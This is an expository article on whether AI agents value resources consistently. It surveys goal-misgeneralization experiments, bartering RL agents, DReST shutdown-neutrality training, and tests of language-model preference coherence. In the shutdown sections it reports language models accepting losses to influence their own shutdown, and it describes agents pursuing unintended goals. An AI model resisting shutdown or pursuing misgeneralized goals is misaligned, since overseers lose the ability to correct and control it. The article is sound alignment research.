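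The best evidence for the coherence view in people comes from markets. Economists call the gap between people's selling and buying prices the endowment effect. In the early 2000s the economist John List gave visitors to a sports-card show one of two collectable items of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Since List handed out the items at random, about half the visitors should have wanted to swap. Inexperienced collectors mostly kept what they had, but professional dealers swapped nearly half the time. List tested whether this was because people without the effect are more likely to become dealers, and found that experience itself played a significant part. In a later experiment, experienced traders also swapped freely between mugs and chocolate bars. What they had learned carried over to goods they didn't normally trade, much as the coherence view predicts.

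### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Labels affect how households spend, even though households can move money between uses and have goals that outlast any one shopping trip. Those are two of the conditions under which the coherence argument is strongest for AI agents. One likely reason labels still matter is poor feedback. Nobody tells a family how much better off it would have been with $20 less food and a new pair of shoes. A card dealer who makes bad swaps will at least notice earnings fall. A developer who rewards an agent for its total profit from a shared budget gives it clearer feedback than either gets, so that agent might come closer to fungibility than people do.

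Some causes of human inconsistency may also be weaker in AI. Mathematical skill affected the results of the laboratory experiment with the subsidised good, and the A-and-D mistake disappeared when people saw the combinations. Both findings suggest that people often fail to do the arithmetic. A capable model can do it easily if it sees both decisions together. If it writes code in one session and runs a shop in another, with no shared memory, it can't combine the decisions, and its narrow bracketing results from how its operator has arranged the work.

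The animal experiments resemble reinforcement learning more closely, but evolution complicates the comparison. Kacelnik and colleagues think wild starlings probably benefit from valuing food by how hungry they were when they found it, because food does an animal more good in hard times. An artificial agent has no such evolutionary history unless its training provides something similar. A starling also sees each coloured signal for the first time in the experiment, whereas a language model has read about money in countless settings before it receives any reward. The animal results are therefore a better guide to small agents that learn entirely from reward than to language models.

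## How do small agents trained by reinforcement treat resources?

Researchers can know everything about a small agent's training, because its neural network starts with random weights and learns only from rewards they chose. They can train it where a resource is useful, change the setting, and see whether it still pursues the resource. In the experiments below, the agents play simple video games, and each run through a game is called an episode.

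### Collecting keys that open nothing

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and nothing for picking up keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

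In the test mazes, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent is carrying. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these pictures and left the remaining chests shut. Its reward was much lower than in training. Langosco and colleagues describe this behaviour but don't count how often it occurred.

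In a maze with K keys and C chests, an agent can open at most min(K, C) chests, so an extra key lets it open another chest only if there are fewer keys than chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a version of the game that includes mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, where all three keys are useful, and mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, where seven of the keys are useless.

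An agent that values keys for their own sake does almost as well in the first maze as one that values only chests. It may pick up some keys earlier than it should, but it still has to find all of them. Valuing keys leads to long detours only in the second maze. Langosco and colleagues' training mazes resembled the first, so the reward did very little to teach the agent that a key is only a means to open a chest. Keys were also easier to learn from, because the agent came across them more often than it earned rewards.

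The discount factor was 0.999 per step, so a detour that delays the last chest by 100 steps reduces its value by about 10%. An agent that valued keys only for what they open would go straight to the chest.

This agent's mistake seems to have been valuing every key, including those it could no longer use, rather than valuing keys differently in different settings. If it valued each key equally, its valuation was fungible in a sense but not instrumental, because the instrumental value of another key falls to zero once the agent has one for every remaining chest. An AI agent that learned to save compute while compute was scarce could similarly keep hoarding it after it had more than it could use, so hoarding alone wouldn't show that an agent had a plan for the resource.

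### How much variety does an agent need?

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what the researchers rewarded. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a game in which the agent dodges enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

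Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent that had seen coins only in the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find them anywhere.

Agents needed more variety to learn other goals. In a maze game, the agent had to reach a piece of cheese that the researchers placed within a region in the upper right corner. As they enlarged the region, the agent became better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The amount of variety also mattered less than whether it distinguished the possible goals from one another. In the coin game, every level had a different layout, which taught the agent to get past obstacles but not to pursue the coin.

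When training doesn't separate two features, the agent's choice between them can be hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues rewarded one agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, so the line's colour and shape both predicted reward perfectly. When they then let the agent choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in the reward had favoured colour.

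CoinRun also provides a test of whether an agent's valuations drive its actions. The agent's network consists of an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. The critic gave much higher values to positions at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent walk through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so anyone who read the estimates as the agent's preferences would have predicted that it would stop there. Instead, the agent kept going right and passed through the wall in all 114 cases.

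Whether an agent is pursuing any goal at all is another question, and Langosco and colleagues propose a way to measure it. They compare two explanations of a path through a grid:

- An agent is heading for some square. The probability of the path τ on this explanation is p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), where each R is a possible goal and η(R) is its prior probability.
- A simple device is choosing each move according to what lies directly ahead. The corresponding sum over possible devices gives p_dev(τ).

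In tests on artificial paths, the measure gave a probability of about 99.99% that the agent was goal-seeking, both for paths that reached the goal wherever it was and for paths that reliably led to the goal's former location. For paths that were mostly random, the probability was about 7%. A high score therefore shows that some goal explains the behaviour, but the agent may still be pursuing the wrong goal.

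### A maze agent with two goals

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of the cheese-seeking agents in detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Shard theorists cite this network as evidence for several goals, each active in different situations. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

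They studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

- from the cheese to the top right corner, in a straight line;
- from the fork in the path to the cheese, in steps;
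- from the fork to the cheese, in a straight line.

The straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the agent's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. Only the number of steps determines how long the agent takes. Seeing cheese nearby seems to have made the agent more likely to pursue it, even when walls made the route long. An agent that weighed the reward only against the time needed to get it would not behave like this. Most of the results also held in over a dozen similar networks.

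The researchers looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, which are grids of numbers, and eleven of them tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced their values with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

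Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a large positive value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must also track cheese in other ways. The agent was hardest to steer towards places far from the route to the top right corner.

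The researchers could also adjust the two goals separately. They worked out how the presence of cheese changed the layer's activity. Subtracting that change made the agent much less likely to seek cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar signal associated with the top right corner made the agent more likely to go there, while subtracting it had no effect. When the researchers subtracted the cheese signal and added the corner signal at the same time, both effects occurred. This surprised them because they had thought the two might interfere.

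These results support the view that training can produce several goals whose influence depends on the situation. They don't show whether the network converts cheese and corners to a common scale before it chooses. Training also didn't reward learning a sensible exchange rate between them, because both goals led to the same part of the maze during training.

### Agents that trade apples and bananas

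Trade should encourage consistent valuation, because an agent has to compare two goods to exchange one for the other. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues tested this at DeepMind with a game called Fruit Market, described in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Half the agents are Apple Farmers, which harvest apples easily but earn 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. The other half are Banana Farmers, with the abilities and rewards reversed. An agent loses a quarter of a point for each step it takes, and a point per turn once it has gone 30 turns without eating.

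Agents can offer up to three of one fruit for up to three of the other. When two agents near each other make compatible offers, the game swaps the fruit. The rules don't set an exchange rate, and at every possible rate both sides do better by trading than by eating what they grow. Even an Apple Farmer who gives three apples for one banana gets 8 points instead of 3.

The agents learned to trade apples for bananas at rates that depended on supply. When apple and banana trees were equally common, they traded one apple for one banana. When the researchers made apple trees twice as common, the usual trade became three apples for two bananas.

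Prices responded less reliably to changes in the agents' preferences. Raising every agent's reward for apples by up to five times increased the price of apples but had almost no effect on how many the agents picked. Raising the reward only for Banana Farmers affected neither price nor production. Johanson and colleagues had expected these farmers to outbid one another for apples, since the game gives priority to the most generous offer.

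The researchers then divided the map into an apple-rich region, a banana-rich region and a middle region with equal numbers of apple and banana trees. In some versions, walls kept the agents in the regions where they started. Agents could trade across thin walls but not thick ones.

| Barrier between regions | Bananas per apple, apple-rich region | Bananas per apple, middle region | Bananas per apple, banana-rich region |
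|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thin walls | 0.67 to 1 | 1, with very few trades away from the walls | 1 to 1.5 |
| Thick walls | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |

Prices in different regions were closer when fruit was easier to move between them. When thick walls separated the regions, an apple was worth nine times as many bananas in one region as in another. Trade across thin walls narrowed this gap, and free movement removed it.

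With thin walls, the price gap meant that agents in the middle region could profit by trading. They could sell two apples for three bananas on one side, then sell those bananas on the other side at two for three apples, and end up with more than four apples. None of them did, but Johanson and colleagues point out that this may have been reasonable, because the middle region had plenty of trees and carrying fruit takes effort.

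When the researchers cut the number of trees in the middle region to a quarter of normal, about half the agents there became merchants. They bought roughly half of the fruit they sold, and earned 22% more than other Apple Farmers in the region or 32% more than other Banana Farmers. At half the normal number, no merchants had appeared.

Even then, exchange rates still differed between regions after hundreds of thousands of episodes, though in theory competition among merchants should have narrowed the difference. Agents in the apple-rich region mostly gave three apples for one banana, while those in the banana-rich region gave three bananas for two apples. A merchant could therefore turn two apples into three bananas and those into nine apples. Crossing the middle region and returning would lose the merchant about 5 points for movement, less than the value of one favourite fruit.

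Prices can differ between regions even if each agent values fruit consistently. In the walled maps, the agents in the apple-rich region never visited the banana-rich one, so the price gap reflects differences between agents. The merchants are a better test of consistency because they traded at both prices. They bought fruit where it was cheap and sold it where it was expensive, as an agent with consistent values should.

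Johanson and colleagues also placed a fixed trader on an undivided map, where it would always buy and sell at one price. When the trader stood in the centre, the agents adopted its price everywhere, whatever that price was. When it stood far from the trees, most agents went back to trading one apple for one banana. In one such experiment, an apple sold for three bananas near the trader and one banana everywhere else.

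Whether agents learned to trade depended on details of the game. Without the hunger penalty, they hardly ever traded and earned far fewer points in total, even though the penalty can only take points away. This was partly because they ate fruit as soon as they picked it, so they had none left to offer and never discovered that they could trade it for something better. They also spent their time slowly gathering their favourite fruit, which left them with little that others wanted. Hunger gave them a reason to carry spare fruit, and carrying it led them to discover trade. An agent can therefore fail to learn what a resource is worth in trade because it has already learned an easier use for it.

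The results also depended on how agents made offers. When they had to build each offer one fruit at a time, trade emerged in only four of fourteen experiments. In those four, the price stayed near one banana per apple even when one kind of tree was twice as common as the other.

### Training agents not to trade off

In these experiments, agents valued resources more consistently when training was varied enough to separate possible goals and when they could trade easily between settings. Scarcity had mixed effects. Constant scarcity hid the difference between wanting keys and wanting what they open, while a shortage of trees led some farmers to compare prices in two regions. Consistency seems to depend on whether the agent faces choices in which valuing resources inconsistently reduces its reward.

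Researchers can also design a reward that discourages an agent from forming an exchange rate. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Elliott Thornley, who defends incomplete preferences against the money-pump arguments, proposes using them to build agents that don't resist being shut down. The agents would be trained to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens before shutdown. Such an agent prefers five coins to three when both trajectories are the same length. It has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, so it has no reason to give up coins to stay switched on.

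Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested the idea with simple agents that collect coins on a grid. The reward rule, called DReST, penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing the same length over a series of episodes. In a simplified form, the reward for an episode is

λⁿ × c / m,

where c is the value of the coins the agent collects, m is the most it could have collected in an episode of that length, and n is the number of earlier episodes in the series in which it chose the same length. The penalty factor λ is between 0 and 1.

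Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent always collects every coin available.

| Choices over four episodes | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always long | 3.44 |
| Short or long at random, with equal chances | 3.71 on average |
| Short and long in turn | 3.80 |

An agent that can't remember its earlier episodes can't deliberately alternate between short and long ones, so its best policy is to choose between them at random. Dividing by m also means that collecting all ten coins in a long episode gives no more reward than collecting both coins in a short one. As in group-relative training, each kind of episode has its own unit of reward. Once the agent has chosen a length, it still gets more reward for collecting more coins.

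The researchers measure both halves of this behaviour. Usefulness is how well the agent collects coins given each length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the formula for neutrality:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l),

where Pr(L = l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer length 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always makes the same choice scores 0.

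The simple agents learned to be both useful and neutral. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. The networks scored near the optimum on both usefulness and neutrality. They were also 11% or 17% more useful, depending on the learning algorithm, than networks trained with a conventional reward, so having no preference between lengths didn't make them worse at collecting coins.

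*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also tested the language models on a choice unlike those in training, in which a model could accept a loss to influence when shutdown would occur. All four models did this less often after DReST training. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than for models trained with a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points lower in a follow-up test where the expected gain from influencing shutdown was low. This is evidence that the training carried over to a new kind of choice, though a model that fully met Thornley's goal would never accept such a loss.

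An agent might choose at random because it is exactly indifferent or because its preferences have a gap. The small-bonus test, which here would mean adding coins to the long episode, can help separate the two. But DReST rewards agents for varying their choices, so an agent that prefers variety could also ignore the extra coins.

These agents show that an agent can be skilled at a task without valuing everything it pursues on a single scale. They are weaker evidence about what ordinary training produces, because the researchers chose a reward that penalises favouring one length over another. Scoring two jobs separately doesn't by itself penalise an agent for valuing resources the same way in both.

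## Do language models' choices fit one consistent ranking?

Researchers know far less about how a language model was trained than about how the coin-collecting agents were, so they tend to study the finished model. They ask it to choose between pairs of outcomes, then check whether its answers fit a single ranking.

### Turning answers into utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they used a selection procedure focused on pairs that seemed close in value and on outcomes that had come up least often. They presented each selected pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

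A language model doesn't always give the same answer twice. To allow for this, the researchers used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. If the mean for x is 1 higher than the mean for y and both variances are 1, the language model should choose x 76% of the time. If both variances are 0.1, it should choose x about 99% of the time. The means form a single ranking, and the variances allow for wavering. The researchers then checked how well these numbers predicted choices that they had left out of the fit.

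Sometimes a model's answer depended on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It reliably chose the car over $1,000, and $10,000 over the car. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as expressing indifference. Counting such answers as an even split between the two options made the fitted utilities predict choices much better across a wide range of models.

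The same answers could also come from a gap in the model's preferences. A small bonus, such as an offer of $3,100, could help show which explanation is right, but the study's three sums were too far apart for this test.

### What the fitted utilities show

If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the pizza customer's. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Larger models also wavered less, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the held-out choices of seven recent models.

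Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, although a single forced choice can't reveal a gap.

In choices between gambles, larger models also came closer to valuing each gamble at its expected utility, even when they had to judge the odds themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of the individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

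To look for instrumental value, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two endings. Suppose one starting state leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, the starting states should be worth 7 and 2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic odds, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. This suggests that the models value some states for what they normally lead to. The coherence view expects an agent to value money and compute in the same way.

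The researchers put the preference questions after long records of software engineering work, and the rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. This bears on the rival view, because the answers might have shifted if coding activated a different set of values. But the questions had nothing to do with the code, so a model could give the same answers about kayaks and asteroids in both places and still treat compute differently when it has a program to run.

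The researchers also scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, and compared these scores with the models' utilities. The correlation with non-coercive power was moderate and didn't change with scale. Larger models were increasingly averse to coercive power, which involves physical force, although some capable models were exceptions. Safety training could explain this aversion. The flat trend for non-coercive power gives no sign that models value power more as they become better at using it, which a simple reading of instrumental convergence might predict.

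### From utilities to exchange rates

To estimate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of each good and fitted a curve to the utility of N units of good X:

U_X(N) = a ln N + b.

The slope a and the constant b can differ between goods. Suppose that a = 1 for both X and Y, and that b is higher for X by ln 10. Then N units of X are worth the same as M units of Y when

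ln N + ln 10 = ln M, or M = 10N.

Ten units of Y are therefore worth as much as one unit of X, at any quantity. With this method, the researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They add that the model may deny having such a preference if asked directly.

The exchange rate is constant in this example only because the slopes are equal. If a were 1 for X and 2 for Y, and b were higher for X by ln 100, then M would equal 10√N, and the rate would depend on the quantity.

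| Units of X | Equally good amount of Y | Units of Y per unit of X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

An agent with these utilities is coherent, since it has a single ranking of all these bundles. But because returns diminish faster for X than for Y, a rate measured at one unit would be wrong by a factor of 100 if applied to 10,000. The published rates also leave out goods that the curve fitted poorly.

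All these rates come from questions of the same form, so they don't show whether a model would give the same rate if asked for a price. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found large inconsistencies when six models put numbers on people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels.

The study also measured an exchange rate between money now and money later. Models chose between $1,000 immediately and another sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of money falls steeply over the first few months of delay and more slowly after that. The fit tended to be better for larger models.

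Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its choices. Suppose an agent multiplies the value of a sum n months away by 1/(1 + 0.1n), and can choose between $100 in ten months and $108 in eleven. Today these are worth $50.00 and $51.43 to it, so it chooses the $108. Ten months later they are worth $100 and $98.18, so it switches to the $100. An agent that discounts by the same percentage every month never reverses its choice in this way.

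So a model's answers can form a nearly perfect ranking on any given day and still lead it to use money inconsistently over time. This assumes that the model would start the same curve over at each date, which the experiment didn't test because every choice started from the present.

### Making one option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test. They changed the outcomes and checked whether the models' choices changed in the right direction.

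Suppose a model prefers a decent generator to a kayak, and an excellent generator to a decent one. By transitivity, it should also prefer the excellent generator to the kayak. If it chooses the kayak instead, its preferences form a cycle.

The researchers built 100 "ladders" from outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' list. Each has seven steps, from the least to the most desirable version of an outcome, with the original in the middle. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the other six versions. People then reviewed the ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked that the order was clear. The models being tested compared every step with 30 fixed outcomes, answering ten times in each order. This gives 3,000 series of seven win rates for each model. A series passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next:

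p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

The table shows the share of series that passed for six models, with and without reasoning (working through the question before answering).

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

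The average across all 16 configurations was 59.5%. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. Their choices contradicted that ordering when they compared the steps with something else.

The pass rate overstates how common these contradictions are, because a single small dip fails a series. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of going the wrong way, only 61% of series would pass. Win rates mostly rose along the ladders, and the upward trend was statistically significant in 77% of series. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a step's position on its ladder helped predict choices they had held out. They conclude that the models respond to how good an option is, but not reliably enough to produce a consistent ranking.

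The pass rate also depends on which fixed outcome the ladder is compared with. If a model prefers that outcome to every version of the generator, all seven win rates are zero and the series passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the lowest share of series with a significant upward trend (58%). All three GPT-5.4 models also had fewer significant trends with reasoning than without it. Part of their improvement with reasoning may therefore come from series where the model made the same choice at every step. Such series are consistent with a single ranking, but they hardly test whether the model can rank the seven versions.

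Pass rates varied by subject. When models answered without reasoning, the rates averaged 68% for ladders about life and species and 38% for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. That is plausible, but the two categories contain only four and three ladders, respectively.

### Does consistency grow with scale?

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences, but Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern. Within the GPT-5.4 family, Mini did better than the larger Standard model both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed 60.0% of series, slightly more than GPT-5.4 Standard did even with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues speculate that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more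 consistent.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) also supports the trend in cycles. It tested 20 models from ten providers on tasks that the models then had to start or complete. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles.

The two results are compatible if scale improves a model's ranking of outcomes that differ a lot in value more than its ranking of outcomes that are close. Three outcomes chosen at random from a list that includes kayaks and asteroid strikes usually differ a lot in value, so a model with a rough ranking will rarely form a cycle. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are much closer in value, so a model can reliably choose a large sum of money over a kayak and still choose inconsistently between the kayak and a slightly better generator.

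Current evidence suggests that larger models are less likely to contradict themselves about outcomes that differ a lot in value, but aren't reliably better at comparing outcomes close in value. The coherence argument allows for this, since an agent loses little from small inconsistencies.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reach a less favourable conclusion about scale, but they measure something else. They gave models tasks with known targets, took at least 30 attempts at each one, and split the error into two parts:

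error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the target, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance's share of the error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger model has 0.05 for each. The larger model has a quarter as much error, but its error-incoherence is 50%, compared with 25% for the small model.

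In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but the same or higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, although they were more accurate on both. Error-incoherence also rose with the length of a model's reasoning in Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain both the longer reasoning and the higher error-incoherence, and *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the matter.

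Hägele and colleagues partly address this by comparing attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, despite similar accuracy. But an attempt may be long because the model got stuck. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4. This fits the ladder experiment, where reasoning helped most of the models tested with and without it. Neither study shows that more reasoning makes a model's preferences less consistent.

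The online post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to the name of the measure. By this definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent, even though it rarely makes mistakes. In the comments, members of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and said they had measured only how consistent errors were across attempts. They still expect the mistakes of very capable models to be scattered rather than aimed at one wrong goal. Some commenters disagree, because developers are training models to finish long tasks, which requires pursuing one goal throughout.

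Error-incoherence is a poor measure of whether preferences are transitive. The pizza customer's preferences are circular, but his choices have no variance because he always gives the same answer to the same question.

### What a good overall fit can hide

A set of fitted utilities can predict most of a model's choices even if the model has more than one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They tested the choices for strong stochastic transitivity. If a model with one noisy ranking chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. The models violated this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the researchers kept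 the wording and order of the options fixed.

The rule assumes that the noise is the same for every outcome. Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome its own variance, so a model will sometimes choose a much worse outcome over one whose utility varies a lot. Choices that fit their formula can therefore break the rule without forming a cycle. But the formula can't explain a cycle in a model's majority choices, and Chawla and colleagues found at least one. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B had to decide whom to sacrifice to a runaway car, it mostly chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

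Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model switches between several internally consistent rankings. Combining these rankings can produce circular preferences, as with the three directors on a company board. A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking. If resources work the same way, a model might trade compute for money at one rate when it answers like an engineer and at another when it answers like a shopkeeper. A single set of utilities would then average the two rates.

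The experiment didn't link the rankings to settings, though, and no independent evidence confirms that the rankings exist inside the models. Some of the inconsistency was also about facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, seemed to switch between ranking Denver third and forty-first by population among 50 American cities.

Tests that offer only two options at a time can miss other problems. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models were almost perfectly transitive when they chose between investment portfolios, with scores from 0.957 to 1.000. But they violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change the relative odds of choosing the first two. An agent running a shop usually has many options, so a ranking fitted to pairwise choices may predict its purchases less well.

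Consistency also varies with the subject. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models chose between moral principles, and only 36 of 60 sets of choices fit a single ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting one.

High accuracy across 500 varied outcomes therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy for resources, which make up a small part of the list. Ajayi and colleagues identify 17 outcomes that are plain sums of money, from $1 to $100 million. Ranking these only requires comparing the numbers. The ladder experiment excluded them because they differ only in quantity, although 15 of its 100 ladders concern personal finances.

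All 17 sums are also described the same way, as money the model can use as it chooses. None is labeled a gift, a wage or a budget for a particular job, so a good fit can't show whether such labels would change how much the model values a dollar. Mara, who values a wage dollar at two gift dollars, could still rank all 17 sums correctly.

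## Do language models put consistent prices on things?

A model can rank options consistently and still put inconsistent prices on them. Managing a budget requires knowing how much each option is worth as well as how the options rank, so researchers have borrowed price-based tests from economics.

### The budget test

One test needs only a record of what an agent bought. Suppose an agent has $9 a day to spend on fruit. On Monday apples cost $2 and bananas cost $1, and it buys 4 apples and 1 banana. On Tuesday apples cost $1 and bananas cost $2, and it buys 1 apple and 4 bananas.

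Tuesday's basket would have cost only $6 on Monday, so the agent could have bought it and had $3 left for more fruit. Likewise, Monday's basket would have cost only $6 on Tuesday. If the agent always prefers more fruit to less, its purchases imply that it prefers each basket to the other, which no utility function that rises with both fruits can explain.

The general rule is the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). When an agent buys a bundle x at prices p, it reveals that it likes x at least as much as any bundle y it could have afforded (p·y ≤ p·x). GARP rules out cycles of these preferences in which at least one rejected bundle was strictly cheaper than the one bought. By Afriat's theorem, an agent's purchases satisfy GARP exactly when they could have come from maximising some continuous, concave utility function that rises with every good. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews,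 2026) points out that if a set of purchases satisfies GARP, therefore, no further test of the same purchases can show that the agent wasn't maximising a utility function.

Economists often use an efficiency index to measure how inconsistent an agent's choices are. They shrink all its budgets by the same fraction until the contradictions disappear. In the fruit example this happens when the $9 budgets fall to $6, so the index is 6/9, or 0.67. A perfectly consistent agent scores 1. Another measure is how much a trader could earn from the inconsistency. A trader could make $3 by buying Tuesday's basket for $6 on Monday and selling it to the agent for $9 on Tuesday, and another $3 by buying Monday's basket at Tuesday's prices and selling it at Monday's. The total profit of $6 is a third of the $18 that the agent spends.

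In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the budget test to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. In each of 25 tasks, the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly chosen prices. They repeated the 25 tasks 100 times for each of four pairs of goods. GPT-3.5's average score was at least 0.997 for every pair, while Americans who did the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. A model was unlikely to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated agents that chose at random violated GARP.

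The results were much worse when the researchers presented the choice differently. In one variation, they expressed prices as points per unit instead of units per point, which left the budgets unchanged. In another, they listed eleven affordable combinations and asked the model to pick one.

| Goods | Original wording | Prices reworded | Eleven listed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
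| Money today and in a month | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and for a stranger | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People also became less consistent, but by less. Some of the drop with listed options may come from the test itself, because even a perfect maximiser can appear to violate GARP when it can choose only certain points on its budget line. This limit on choices can't explain the effect of rewording the prices.

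An agent can score high without responding to prices. One that always spent everything on meat, for example, would get a perfect score. Chen and colleagues therefore also checked whether the model bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. With the original wording it did so very reliably, with correlations of −0.95 or stronger. After the rewording, the correlation for the risky assets was only −0.05, although the model still scored 0.901 on the efficiency index. When it divided money between itself and a stranger, the correlation was +0.27, so it tended to buy more of whichever was more expensive.

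Newer evidence is also mixed. Andrews notes that a test with two goods and few budgets gives a model few chances to fail, and cites later work in which assigning a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made its purchases substantially less consistent. Other researchers have built money pumps that exploit models' circular preferences. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and, by Andrews's account, found widespread violations, though models complied substantially better when they reasoned more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that language models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others.

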